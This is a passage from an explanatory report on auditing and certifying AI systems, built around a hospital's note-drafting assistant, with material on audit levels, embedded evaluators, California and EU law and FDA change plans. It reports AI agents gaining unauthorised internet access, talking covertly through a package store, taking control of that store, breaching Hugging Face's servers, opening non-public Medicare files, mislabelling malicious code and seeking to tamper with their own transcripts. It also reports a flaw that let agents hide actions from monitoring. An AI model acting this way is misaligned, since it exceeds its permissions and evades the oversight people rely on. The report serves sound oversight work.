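Text search returned every line that mentioned a check or a delegation. The structured query searched for one named rule, or followed the link from the action to the request behind it. Both methods had a recall of 1.0, meaning they returned every correct result.

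The advantage would probably differ in size in a real investigation, because Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures, wrote the queries, ran the test once, and compared their records with a plain log rather than a mature audit product. A more careful text search would have returned fewer than 79 lines. But the basic problem is realistic. If most notes have an allergy heading, a search for "allergy" returns most of the hospital's notes. The officer can get a usable list by querying for notes drafted under prompt version 31 with nothing below that heading.

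### Using AI to read the logs

Investigators can use a record's fields to answer only the questions that somebody foresaw. To answer the rest, someone has to read the free text, and there may be far too much of it. Many of METR's 1,300 transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if each had contained only one million, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed more than 30 working years to read them all.

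METR gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. The agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. One agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The search for falsified transcripts missed a case that METR knew about from other evidence. The share of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts also depended on the definition used, and was at least 20% under a strict definition and around 50% under looser ones.

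Summaries could mislead even when they said nothing plainly false. One AI reviewer described an agent that had submitted malicious code under an innocuous label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second reviewer to look again, and it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too serious. So agreement between two copies of one model is weak evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it was misleading them.

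An investigator can limit these problems with a few rules. The AI reviewer should give the entry number and exact words behind each finding, so that ordinary software can confirm that the quotation exists. A person should then read a random sample of raw entries without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. The sample has to include entries that the reviewer did not flag, since those are where missed cases are. Suppose the officer has an AI system search a day's 10,000 notes for omitted allergies:

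```
flagged        200   she reads  50, 40 are real   →  about 160 real
not flagged  9,800   she reads 300,  3 are real   →  about  98 missed
```

The reviewer has found only about 160 of an estimated 258 omissions, or 62%, although 80% of its flags are correct. The estimate of missed cases is rough because it is based on three omissions found in 300 unflagged notes. The true number missed could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 280, so the investigator would need to read more unflagged notes before telling the hospital how many patients are affected.

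To reconstruct an incident from the records, the raw entries have to be understandable on their own. METR found spot checks difficult because the agents' messages made little sense out of context. The officer should read each draft beside its transcript, starting with cases where she already knows the answer.

### Recording is not noticing

OpenAI had evidence of trouble weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents using the package store to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A second alert on 5 July led responders to discover that agents had taken control of the store. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

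OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The company began stopping the tests on 19 July, following a third alert and 22 days after the first. Better logging would not have shortened that delay much, because people had read the evidence and misjudged it.

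Other cases from 2026 also came to light slowly. An OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed incidents that dated back to April. Such delays can occur because nobody recorded the event, nobody read the record, or the company took time to investigate before disclosing it. The dates don't show which explanation applies, so a company that discloses an incident should also state when it first had a record of it and what led someone to examine it.

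OpenAI now plans to have AI systems monitor its agents' reasoning and actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, an attack is easier to detect when its pattern is already known. Staff may also stop taking alerts seriously if too many are false, and the report gives no false alarm rate.

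The hospital needs a smaller version of the same arrangement. Every alert should have a named owner and a deadline, and the trail should record who closed it and why, including any decision to carry on. To test this, the hospital can occasionally play the assistant a mock consultation, add a draft that omits an allergy to a dummy patient's chart, and time how long someone takes to report the omission.

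## Choosing an auditor and giving it access

Anyone can use hashes to confirm that the vendor has not altered an entry, but judging whether a safeguard was adequate takes expertise. If the safeguard was an automatic check for headings on a system that drafts allergy lists, the audit needs a clinician who knows which omissions are dangerous, a statistician who can plan a sample, and an engineer who can re-run the model. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes guidelines that call for more, including experts in privacy and cybersecurity and a study of the incentives inside the company.

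The hospital's safety officer may have the skills to do the audit, but she is not independent. Her employer chose the assistant and the hospital's clinician signed the note, so the patient's lawyer has reason to doubt any report the officer writes that clears the hospital. The hospital therefore needs an outside auditor, and it has to settle who selects the auditor, who pays, what the auditor may see and publish, and to whom the auditor is liable.

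### Four levels of assurance

An auditor with less access has to rely more on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models.

| Level | Time and access | What a reader may conclude | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions, a few internal documents | One system has no glaring faults | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any concealment |
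| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, past incidents, interviews | The company did what it claims in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years. All weights, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties |
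| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs throughout, attested hardware, surprise inspections | The conclusion holds even if a well-funded company tries to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs its own tests, can switch off the filters that block some answers, and interviews a few key staff. It might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding goes out of date quickly and provides little information about the company's other systems.

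At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and compares decision records with written policy. It also checks that the model it tested is the one customers receive. It can expose sloppiness and selective reporting of good results, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving it.

At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system or decision and also accounts for the company's use of computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as unexplained processor time. At AAL-4, which borrows from arms control, several teams work independently and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues think a US-China agreement on AI safety might need audits of this kind.

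Brundage and colleagues place the best auditing practice as of December 2025 at AAL-1. At that time, most outside evaluators had only API access, worked under confidential contracts, and produced one-off assessments. METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks was among the first audits to reach AAL-1. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and governments invested heavily.

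The levels are a proposal, and Brundage and colleagues call their descriptions preliminary sketches. They want others to measure whether two auditors with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if the proposal succeeded.

### The level the hospital needs

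The hospital should ask for AAL-2 access to its vendor, limited to the drafting assistant. Suppose the vendor's policy requires a test before every prompt change, but staff skipped the test for version 31. An AAL-1 auditor would read the policy and probably miss the lapse. An AAL-2 auditor would ask for the test results and try to reproduce some of them.

The hospital has less influence over the model company and will usually have to rely on an audit that someone else commissioned. An AAL-2 report would help because it covers whether the audited model is the deployed one. If the hospital suspects deliberate substitution, it can also use the anchored records, re-runs or attestations from its own trail. These give strong evidence about substitution without an AAL-4 audit, but none about the rest of the company.

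Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a hospital with 3.65 million notes a year about 27 cents a note, or about 1.4 cents if 20 hospitals of that size split the cost. An audit of one drafting product may well cost less than an audit of a frontier developer.

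Hospitals can make an audit a condition of purchase. Brundage expects large customers and insurers to push for audits even where no law requires them, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

Wide access does not help if the auditor examines the wrong thing. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an accurate finding about one part can mislead readers about the whole. Each could happen at the hospital:

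| Mistake | Example |
|---|---|
| Auditing only the most visible system | The auditor tests the assistant in the adult clinics, but the children's clinic uses a different version |
| Missing a change of configuration | The auditor tests prompt version 31 after the clinics have moved to version 32 |
| Testing parts separately | The model lists the allergy, but the vendor's template drops it |
| Checking security in one place | The API is secure, but too many of the vendor's staff can open stored transcripts |

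### Evaluators inside the AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with an employee's level of access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI had already run a small trial from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents, as Reuters reports in The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and kept their devices on the premises. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary.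 OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

In October, Anthropic announced a deal to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools. The deal excludes Anthropic's model designs, which the company considers especially likely to leak, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a story from the Wall Street Journal.

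OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is to place six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether the company's models could secretly work against it. They may study training data, unreleased models and monitoring records. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo's assessment resembles an AAL-2 audit in length and depth, but it covers one type of risk instead of the whole company.

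Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer trial. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

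The hospital should ask for similar but slightly stronger terms. The vendor could correct factual errors in a draft report and have its objections printed, but the auditor would write the conclusions. The hospital should receive the full report. Patients could get a public summary, with a signed statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

### The dispute over contact with outside evaluators

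Evaluators learn a good deal from talking with staff, but these conversations can be risky for employees. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked to see their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person.

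The two sides disagree about what happened. Korbak said OpenAI accused him of breaching trust by contacting a third party through unapproved channels. He also wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, although contact with METR was part of his job. The three researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. They had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to monitor. They fear OpenAI will use their dismissal as an excuse to restrict outside oversight.

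OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. In its statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI describes a breach that went beyond what the researchers' public letter covers, but it gives no details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

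Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator. An audit contract can reduce this risk by naming an approved channel, listing off-limits topics, and barring any penalty for answering the auditor's questions through that channel. The auditor also needs to be able to interview staff without a manager present. The same protection should cover the hospital's clinicians, who may otherwise be reluctant to admit to signing drafts without reading them.

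### What the law requires

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) does not require any company to hire one. The agency must include procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO's status and consider grounds such as false statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

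AB 1405 creates a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. Under both laws, a covered audit is an audit of controls necessary for compliance with state law. If the hospital hires someone only to find out how often drafts omit allergies, that audit may not be covered.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes AB 1405's requirements for registered auditors. They may not review their own earlier work, and they must keep reports and supporting documents for ten years. They also may not assign someone to an audit within 12 months of that person having material responsibility for a system at the audited company. The rule on auditors leaving to work for a company they audit is weaker. The legislature's digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026),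 mentions a ban on negotiating for or accepting such a job only while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

Governor Gavin Newsom then brought some deadlines forward. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), the agency must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. Another California law, SB 1119, already requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026).

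Newsom also convened four experts, who published their recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The recommendations are not yet law, and they address only catastrophic risks, so they would do little for a patient with a faulty visit note.

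No federal law requires such audits. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would place outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord.

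### Will companies choose lenient auditors?

Supporters of licensed private auditors argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to test models themselves. Brundage and colleagues add that a private body can pay more than a government and so compete with AI companies for staff. Andrew Freedman, who heads SB 813's sponsor, Fathom, argues that if private organisations establish the facts, governments can set the standards without politics distorting the tests.

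In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, independent policy analyst Keller Scholl draws on the history of credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate how safe each bundle was. According to Scholl, a bank that did not get the top rating could go to a more compliant agency. Strict agencies lost business at once, while the penalties for lenient ones came about a decade later and never threatened their survival. The government had certified the agencies, but certification alone did not prevent lenient ratings.

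A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive could be for an AI auditor. Suppose the auditor charges $500,000 and a satisfied client will hire it five more times. A regulator repeats one audit in ten and always recognises leniency when it does so:

```
future fees that a strict report puts at risk   5 × $500,000       =  $2,500,000
expected cost of a $745,000 fine                0.1 × $745,000     =     $74,500
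expected cost of losing a licence worth $30m    0.1 × $30,000,000  =  $3,000,000
```

The fine in the second line is what the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid, according to Scholl. With a fine of that size, leniency would be very profitable for an auditor. The threat of losing its licence could deter it, but only if the regulator is willing to close an auditor. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left, and AI auditing could have the same problem.

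The analogy is weaker because a bad audit may harm others more than the buyer. A hospital may have to compensate a patient, so it has some reason to want a strict auditor. But the patient bears most of the harm, and some hospitals may prefer a cheap product with a certificate that is easy to get. Scholl expects some buyers of AI to behave this way because they don't bear all of its risks.

SB 813 deals with only part of the problem. It lets an IVO accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report but not the incentive created by the $2.5 million of repeat business.

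### Assigned auditors, pooled funds and audits of auditors

If an official chooses the auditor, the company can't reward leniency with another contract. California's expert group recommends that the state consider this, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve testing, because better auditors would get no more work than poor ones. Officials could avoid this by giving more assignments to auditors whose findings hold up when someone repeats their audits. But the officials would then need enough expertise to judge the results, and private auditors are meant to make up for a shortage of that expertise.

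Under pooled funding, a company does not pay its auditor directly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that Anthropic has endorsed the idea. Brundage and colleagues likewise want AAL-3 auditors to receive no money from the companies they audit.

Auditors paid from a common fund still depend on companies for access. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard evaluators say they have to be careful if they want companies to let them back in. A common fund would therefore work better with a legal or contractual right of access that a company cannot withdraw after an unfavourable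 report.

Auditors may need supervision too. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It would set standards, have a second auditor repeat some audits, and revoke the accreditation of auditors that fall short. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing to limit industry influence. An anchored trail would make repeat audits more reliable because the second auditor could confirm that it has the same entries as the first.

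Hospitals that use the same vendor could jointly choose an auditor without waiting for a national system. They could fix the fee in advance and have the vendor pay it into a common account, but the vendor could not dismiss the auditor. Because hospitals also have an interest in hiding their clinicians' mistakes, the group should give patients' representatives a say in the choice. The contract should guarantee the auditor access for the whole term and entitle the auditor to treat an unexplained refusal of access as evidence against whoever refused.

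### Liability and remedies

The auditor needs some financial reason to be careful, but too much liability could drive good auditors away. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of a lawsuit, because they are typically much smaller than AI companies. They propose legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. The hospital's contract could cap damages for honest mistakes at a multiple of the fee and set no cap for knowingly false statements. It should also state that the hospital and affected patients may rely on the report, because otherwise they may have no claim against an auditor that the vendor hired.

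The vendor could also use an audit in its defence. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but says courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. The patient's lawyer could use the audit trail to respond, for instance by showing that the vendor changed the prompt after the audit.

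Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, doubts that better auditors would be enough, because outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026). California's new laws partly support her view. A registered auditor must include remedies in its report, but the sanctions in AB 1405 apply to auditors who break the rules, not to companies that ignore a finding.

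OpenAI's summer trial is mixed evidence. Nobody had forced the company to patch the flaws, and it told the evaluators that it had patched every one affecting its production safeguards. But METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. Voluntary repair is also easier when it costs little, and a company may resist if the remedy is to withdraw a product.

The hospital can use its contract with the vendor to add the missing requirement to act on audit findings. If the auditor finds that drafts omit allergies more often than agreed, the contract could give the vendor 14 days to fix the fault and require it to pay for the auditor to check the fix. Until the fix passes that check, the hospital could withhold fees and have clinicians write the allergy section themselves. For a more dangerous fault, the contract should let the hospital switch the assistant off the same day without penalty.

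## Writing a certificate with conditions

Few patients or doctors will read a full audit report. They need a short statement of how far they can rely on the assistant, and a certificate can provide one.

A certificate without conditions can mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose the auditor tests the assistant on 1 September and the vendor puts "independently certified" on its website. A week later the vendor changes the prompt and the assistant's drafts begin to omit allergies, but the claim stays on the website. A certificate for a kettle doesn't have this problem because the kettle stays as the factory made it, whereas software on another company's computers can change between two appointments without anything being delivered to the hospital.

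Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to include their assumptions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. A conditional certificate applies this idea. It is a statement that a system met certain requirements, and it holds only for a named version, use and period, and only while named parties carry out certain duties.

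### The parts of a conditional certificate

| Part | What it should contain | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| System identity | A commitment to the weights, and the versions or hashes of the prompt, tools, settings and other software | The vendor changes the prompt and keeps the certificate |
| Permitted use | The patients, setting and language, and the human checks that the auditor assumed | The children's clinic relies on a test with adults |
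| Tests and thresholds | Each test, its pass mark, the date someone fixed the pass mark, and the result | The vendor reports only the tests it passed |
| Evidence | What the auditor examined and what it took on trust | Readers assume that the auditor checked everything |
| Duties | Who logs, monitors and reports changes, and who checks that they do | Monitoring stops and nobody notices |
| Expiry | A fixed end date | An old result stays in circulation for years |
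| Suspension | The events that suspend the certificate, and what the hospital does in the meantime | Everyone agrees there is a fault, but the assistant stays on |

The expiry date limits how long the certificate stays valid after a change that nobody would think to report. For example, the hospital may start to see older patients with longer medication lists while the software stays the same.

### The hospital's certificate

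A certificate for the drafting assistant might look like this:

```
CERTIFICATE 0031      issued 15 September 2026

1 SYSTEM
  model              M-4.2, weights 6fa17c09…
  prompt             version 31, 0e67b4d9…
  vendor app         5.18.0, a9d3710c…
  chart connector    66f2c85e…
  automatic checks   rule set 12
  temperature        0.2

**2 PERMITTED USE**

This certificate permits the system to draft notes of adult primary care visits in English for the clinician who was present to check and sign. It does not permit use for children's visits or emergency triage.

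3 TESTS   500 mock consultations, run 1 September
          pass marks anchored 20 August
  no serious omission    at least 475 of 500    result 481
  allergy listed         at least  97 of 100    result  98

4 EVIDENCE
  Examined   attested test result, records of 20 past changes,
             interviews with six of the vendor's staff
  On trust   the model company's account of its training data

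5 DUTIES
  Vendor     logs and anchors every draft, and reports
             planned changes 14 days ahead
  Hospital   checks 300 random notes a month against the
             recordings, and reports serious errors in 3 days
  Auditor    compares hashes and anchors daily, by software

The vendor rents M-4.2 from a model company. With each draft, the vendor supplies the model company's signed statement that weights 6fa17c09… produced it. Each month, the auditor re-runs 100 drafts chosen at random after the vendor has anchored them. The vendor obtains 30 days' notice before the model company changes or retires M-4.2. Drafts from any other model, including a backup, carry the label "uncertified". If another model replaces M-4.2 without notice, this certificate lapses from the first affected draft.

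7 EXPIRY       14 March 2027

8 SUSPENSION   unreported change, 24 hours without an anchor,
               missed monthly check, or refusal of access.
               Clinicians write their own notes until the
               auditor lifts the suspension.
```

Clause 6e protects the patient with the penicillin allergy. Suppose the model company began using a cheaper model on 3 October and the auditor found out on 20 October. If the certificate lapsed only on the day of discovery, it would still cover her note of 6 October, even though the model that wrote it had never passed the test.

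The model company hasn't signed this certificate and owes the hospital nothing under it. Clause 6 therefore places the duties on the vendor, which needs matching terms in its contract with the model company. If the model company refuses to sign statements about its weights, the auditor can still issue a weaker certificate. That certificate would list the model's identity on the "on trust" line, and the auditor would have to rely on tests of the model's outputs.

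European law gives some vendors more leverage over their model suppliers. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the July amendments to the AI Act, includes a rule for companies that supply a model for use in a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Authorities can fine those who break this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The rule does not cover vendors whose assistants are not high-risk, so they have to negotiate these terms themselves.

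The assistant failed 19 of 500 mock consultations, or 3.8%. If real visits resemble the mock ones, about 380 of the hospital's 10,000 daily drafts would contain a serious omission. Given the size of the test, the figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 590. The certificate would still be valid, because it assumes that a clinician catches most of these omissions before signing. The vendor should print the number of failures beside the word "certified".

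### Certificates for an organisation, a system and one output

Companies use the word "certified" for three quite different claims.

| Certificate for | What a patient or doctor may infer | What they may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation's management | The vendor has procedures for managing AI risks, and an auditor found that it followed them in the cases sampled | That any particular product works well |
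| A system | This version passed these tests for this use | That it still does after a change, or that every draft is right |
| A single output | This draft came from the certified version | That the draft is correct |

A certificate for a single output doesn't need an expiry date, because it describes a past event. A patient's lawyer, for example, can use it years later if the signature or proof behind it is still secure. It is most useful together with a certificate for the system, and attested test results or proofs can link the two.

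The best-known certificate for an organisation's management of AI is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It covers matters such as policies, responsibilities, risk assessment and the correction of problems. A certification body audits the organisation on a three-year cycle, following the general rules for management system certificates in ISO/IEC 17021-1. After the initial audit, the body carries out a surveillance audit of only part of the system at least once a year, and a full recertification audit before the three years end.

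Such an audit could reveal that the vendor's staff skipped a required approval, but it would not measure how often the drafts omit allergies. The vendor could also replace its model many times between surveillance audits and keep the certificate, as long as it followed its procedures.

AgentCertified, a site that markets certification, acknowledges that ISO/IEC 42001 certification is voluntary and separate from the assessment that the EU's AI Act requires. It also claims that insurers increasingly use such certificates to judge how well a company manages its AI. An insurer that did so would learn something about the vendor's discipline but little about the risk from a particular assistant.

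### Self-assessment and certificates under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system can get its CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, in two ways. The provider may assess the system and declare that it conforms, or a notified body may assess it first. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that the provider affixes the mark in both cases. If a notified body took part, its identification number follows the mark, but few patients would know to look for it.

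In seven of the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including employment and education, providers assess their own systems through an internal procedure with no notified body, according to the European Commission's *Article 43*. In the eighth area, biometrics, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the official standards or specifications. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other seven areas.

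Medical devices follow the assessment procedure in EU device law, and that assessment includes the AI Act's requirements. The medical technology industry had hoped for a simpler arrangement, but MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that these products remain subject to both sets of rules.

The European Commission's *Article 44* limits certificates from notified bodies to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for Annex III systems. Each extension requires a reassessment. The four-year limit affects only biometric systems, because nobody issues certificates for the other Annex III uses. A provider that has assessed its own recruitment software therefore has no certificate to renew.

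If the vendor changed the prompt of the hospital's assistant once a month, a five-year certificate could span 60 versions. The Act has two other rules to deal with this. First, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the provider can appeal. Second, the provider must reassess the system or have it reassessed after a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with the same customer.

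Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications. Article 43 states this only for systems that continue to learn after their release, which the hospital's assistant does not do. But the definition in Article 3(23) applies to other systems too. Under it, a change is substantial only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The vendor could plan a new heading for allergies in advance. Planning a move to the next model is harder, because the vendor can't assess a model that doesn't exist yet. It could specify the tests that the new model must pass, but the Act does not make clear whether that would be enough.

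None of this has been tested in practice on high-risk systems, because the requirements behind the assessments do not apply yet. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists delays in technical standards and in national assessment arrangements among the reasons for amending the law. A system already on the market when the requirements start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

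### Change plans at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. An assistant that only drafts notes may not count as a device in the United States, but the method would suit it well. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes a plan with three parts, and the current edition, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps them:

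1. A description of each planned change. The vendor might propose to add an allergy heading to the prompt.
2. A protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance. The vendor might have to run 500 new mock consultations and pass at least 475.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks. A fixed heading might prompt the model to write "no known allergies" when nobody had asked about them.

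The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. The plan should contain only a limited number of specific, testable changes. "Improve the notes" would be too vague. Test data should be independent of the data used to develop the model and generally come from several sites.

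An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff who are not ultrasound specialists capture images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future modifications.

If a manufacturer releases a new version that misses its plan's acceptance criteria, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or seek a court order. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises that any change outside the plan will need a new submission. The FDA's 2024 text is less strict, since a minor change that wouldn't otherwise need a submission doesn't need one just because the plan leaves it out. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission.

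One of the FDA's rules also guards against gradual decline. Many manufacturers get a device onto the American market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes were made under the plan. The hospital's certificate needs a similar fixed point, which the pass mark of 475 out of 500 provides. If each new version could instead score one percentage point less than the one before, the assistant could fall from 96.2% to 91.2% after five updates, and the expected number of drafts with serious omissions would rise from 380 to 880 a day.

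The weakness of the approach is that the manufacturer tests each planned change itself. When the FDA reviews a later application, it does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under an authorised plan were adequate. For devices that use generative AI, FDA slides suggest that the agency may also require a plan for monitoring performance after release. The hospital can go further and have its auditor test each planned change.

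### AIUC-1 and a comparison of the schemes

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the AI Underwriting Company. It combines an audit of a vendor's safeguards with technical tests of the product. The certificate lasts a year, but the vendor must repeat the tests at least every quarter to keep it. That is the shortest fixed interval between tests among the schemes compared here, but a vendor can still change its prompt many times in three months.

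The company behind the standard also sells insurance for AI agents, which gives it mixed incentives. It would lose money if certified products caused many insured losses, so it has reason to want demanding tests. But it also gains customers if many products pass. It pays nothing for harm the policy doesn't cover, which could include much of what a patient suffers. Two people from the company helped write the auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which includes a call for governments to clarify insurance coverage for AI risks.

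| Scheme | What it covers | Who assesses it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, self-assessment | A high-risk system | The provider | Until a substantial modification |
| EU AI Act, notified body | A high-risk system | An outside body | Up to four or five years, or until a substantial modification |
| FDA change plan | A medical device and its planned changes | The FDA at first, then the manufacturer for each change | No fixed term |
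| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | A certification body | Three years, with surveillance at least yearly |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the company's safeguards | An outside auditor and testers | One year, with tests at least quarterly |

None of these schemes covers everything in the hospital's sample certificate. The FDA's plan is the best template for handling changes, while AIUC-1 is a better one for regular testing. The hospital itself would have to add the commitment to the weights and the clause on the rented model.

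### When real use falls outside the scope

A vendor can make its product easier to certify by narrowing the permitted use. It might test the assistant only on adult visits in quiet rooms and then sell it to the whole hospital. If 3,000 of the 10,000 daily notes came from children's clinics and telephone consultations, the certificate would not apply to those notes, but every clinician would see the same certification mark.

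The European Commission has tried to close a similar loophole. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts. Mondaq reports that the guidelines treat linked systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The guidelines are a draft, so there is no evidence yet of how well this works.

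A narrow scope can also shift responsibility to the customer. Ranking emergency patients by urgency is a listed high-risk use under the AI Act. If the hospital used the assistant for this, the hospital could become the provider, with all of a provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but it is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

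Before accepting a certificate, the hospital should compare the permitted use with its own appointment list. Afterwards, software can use the deployment label in each trail entry to count the notes that fall outside the permitted use and alert someone if there are any.

### Thresholds chosen after the results

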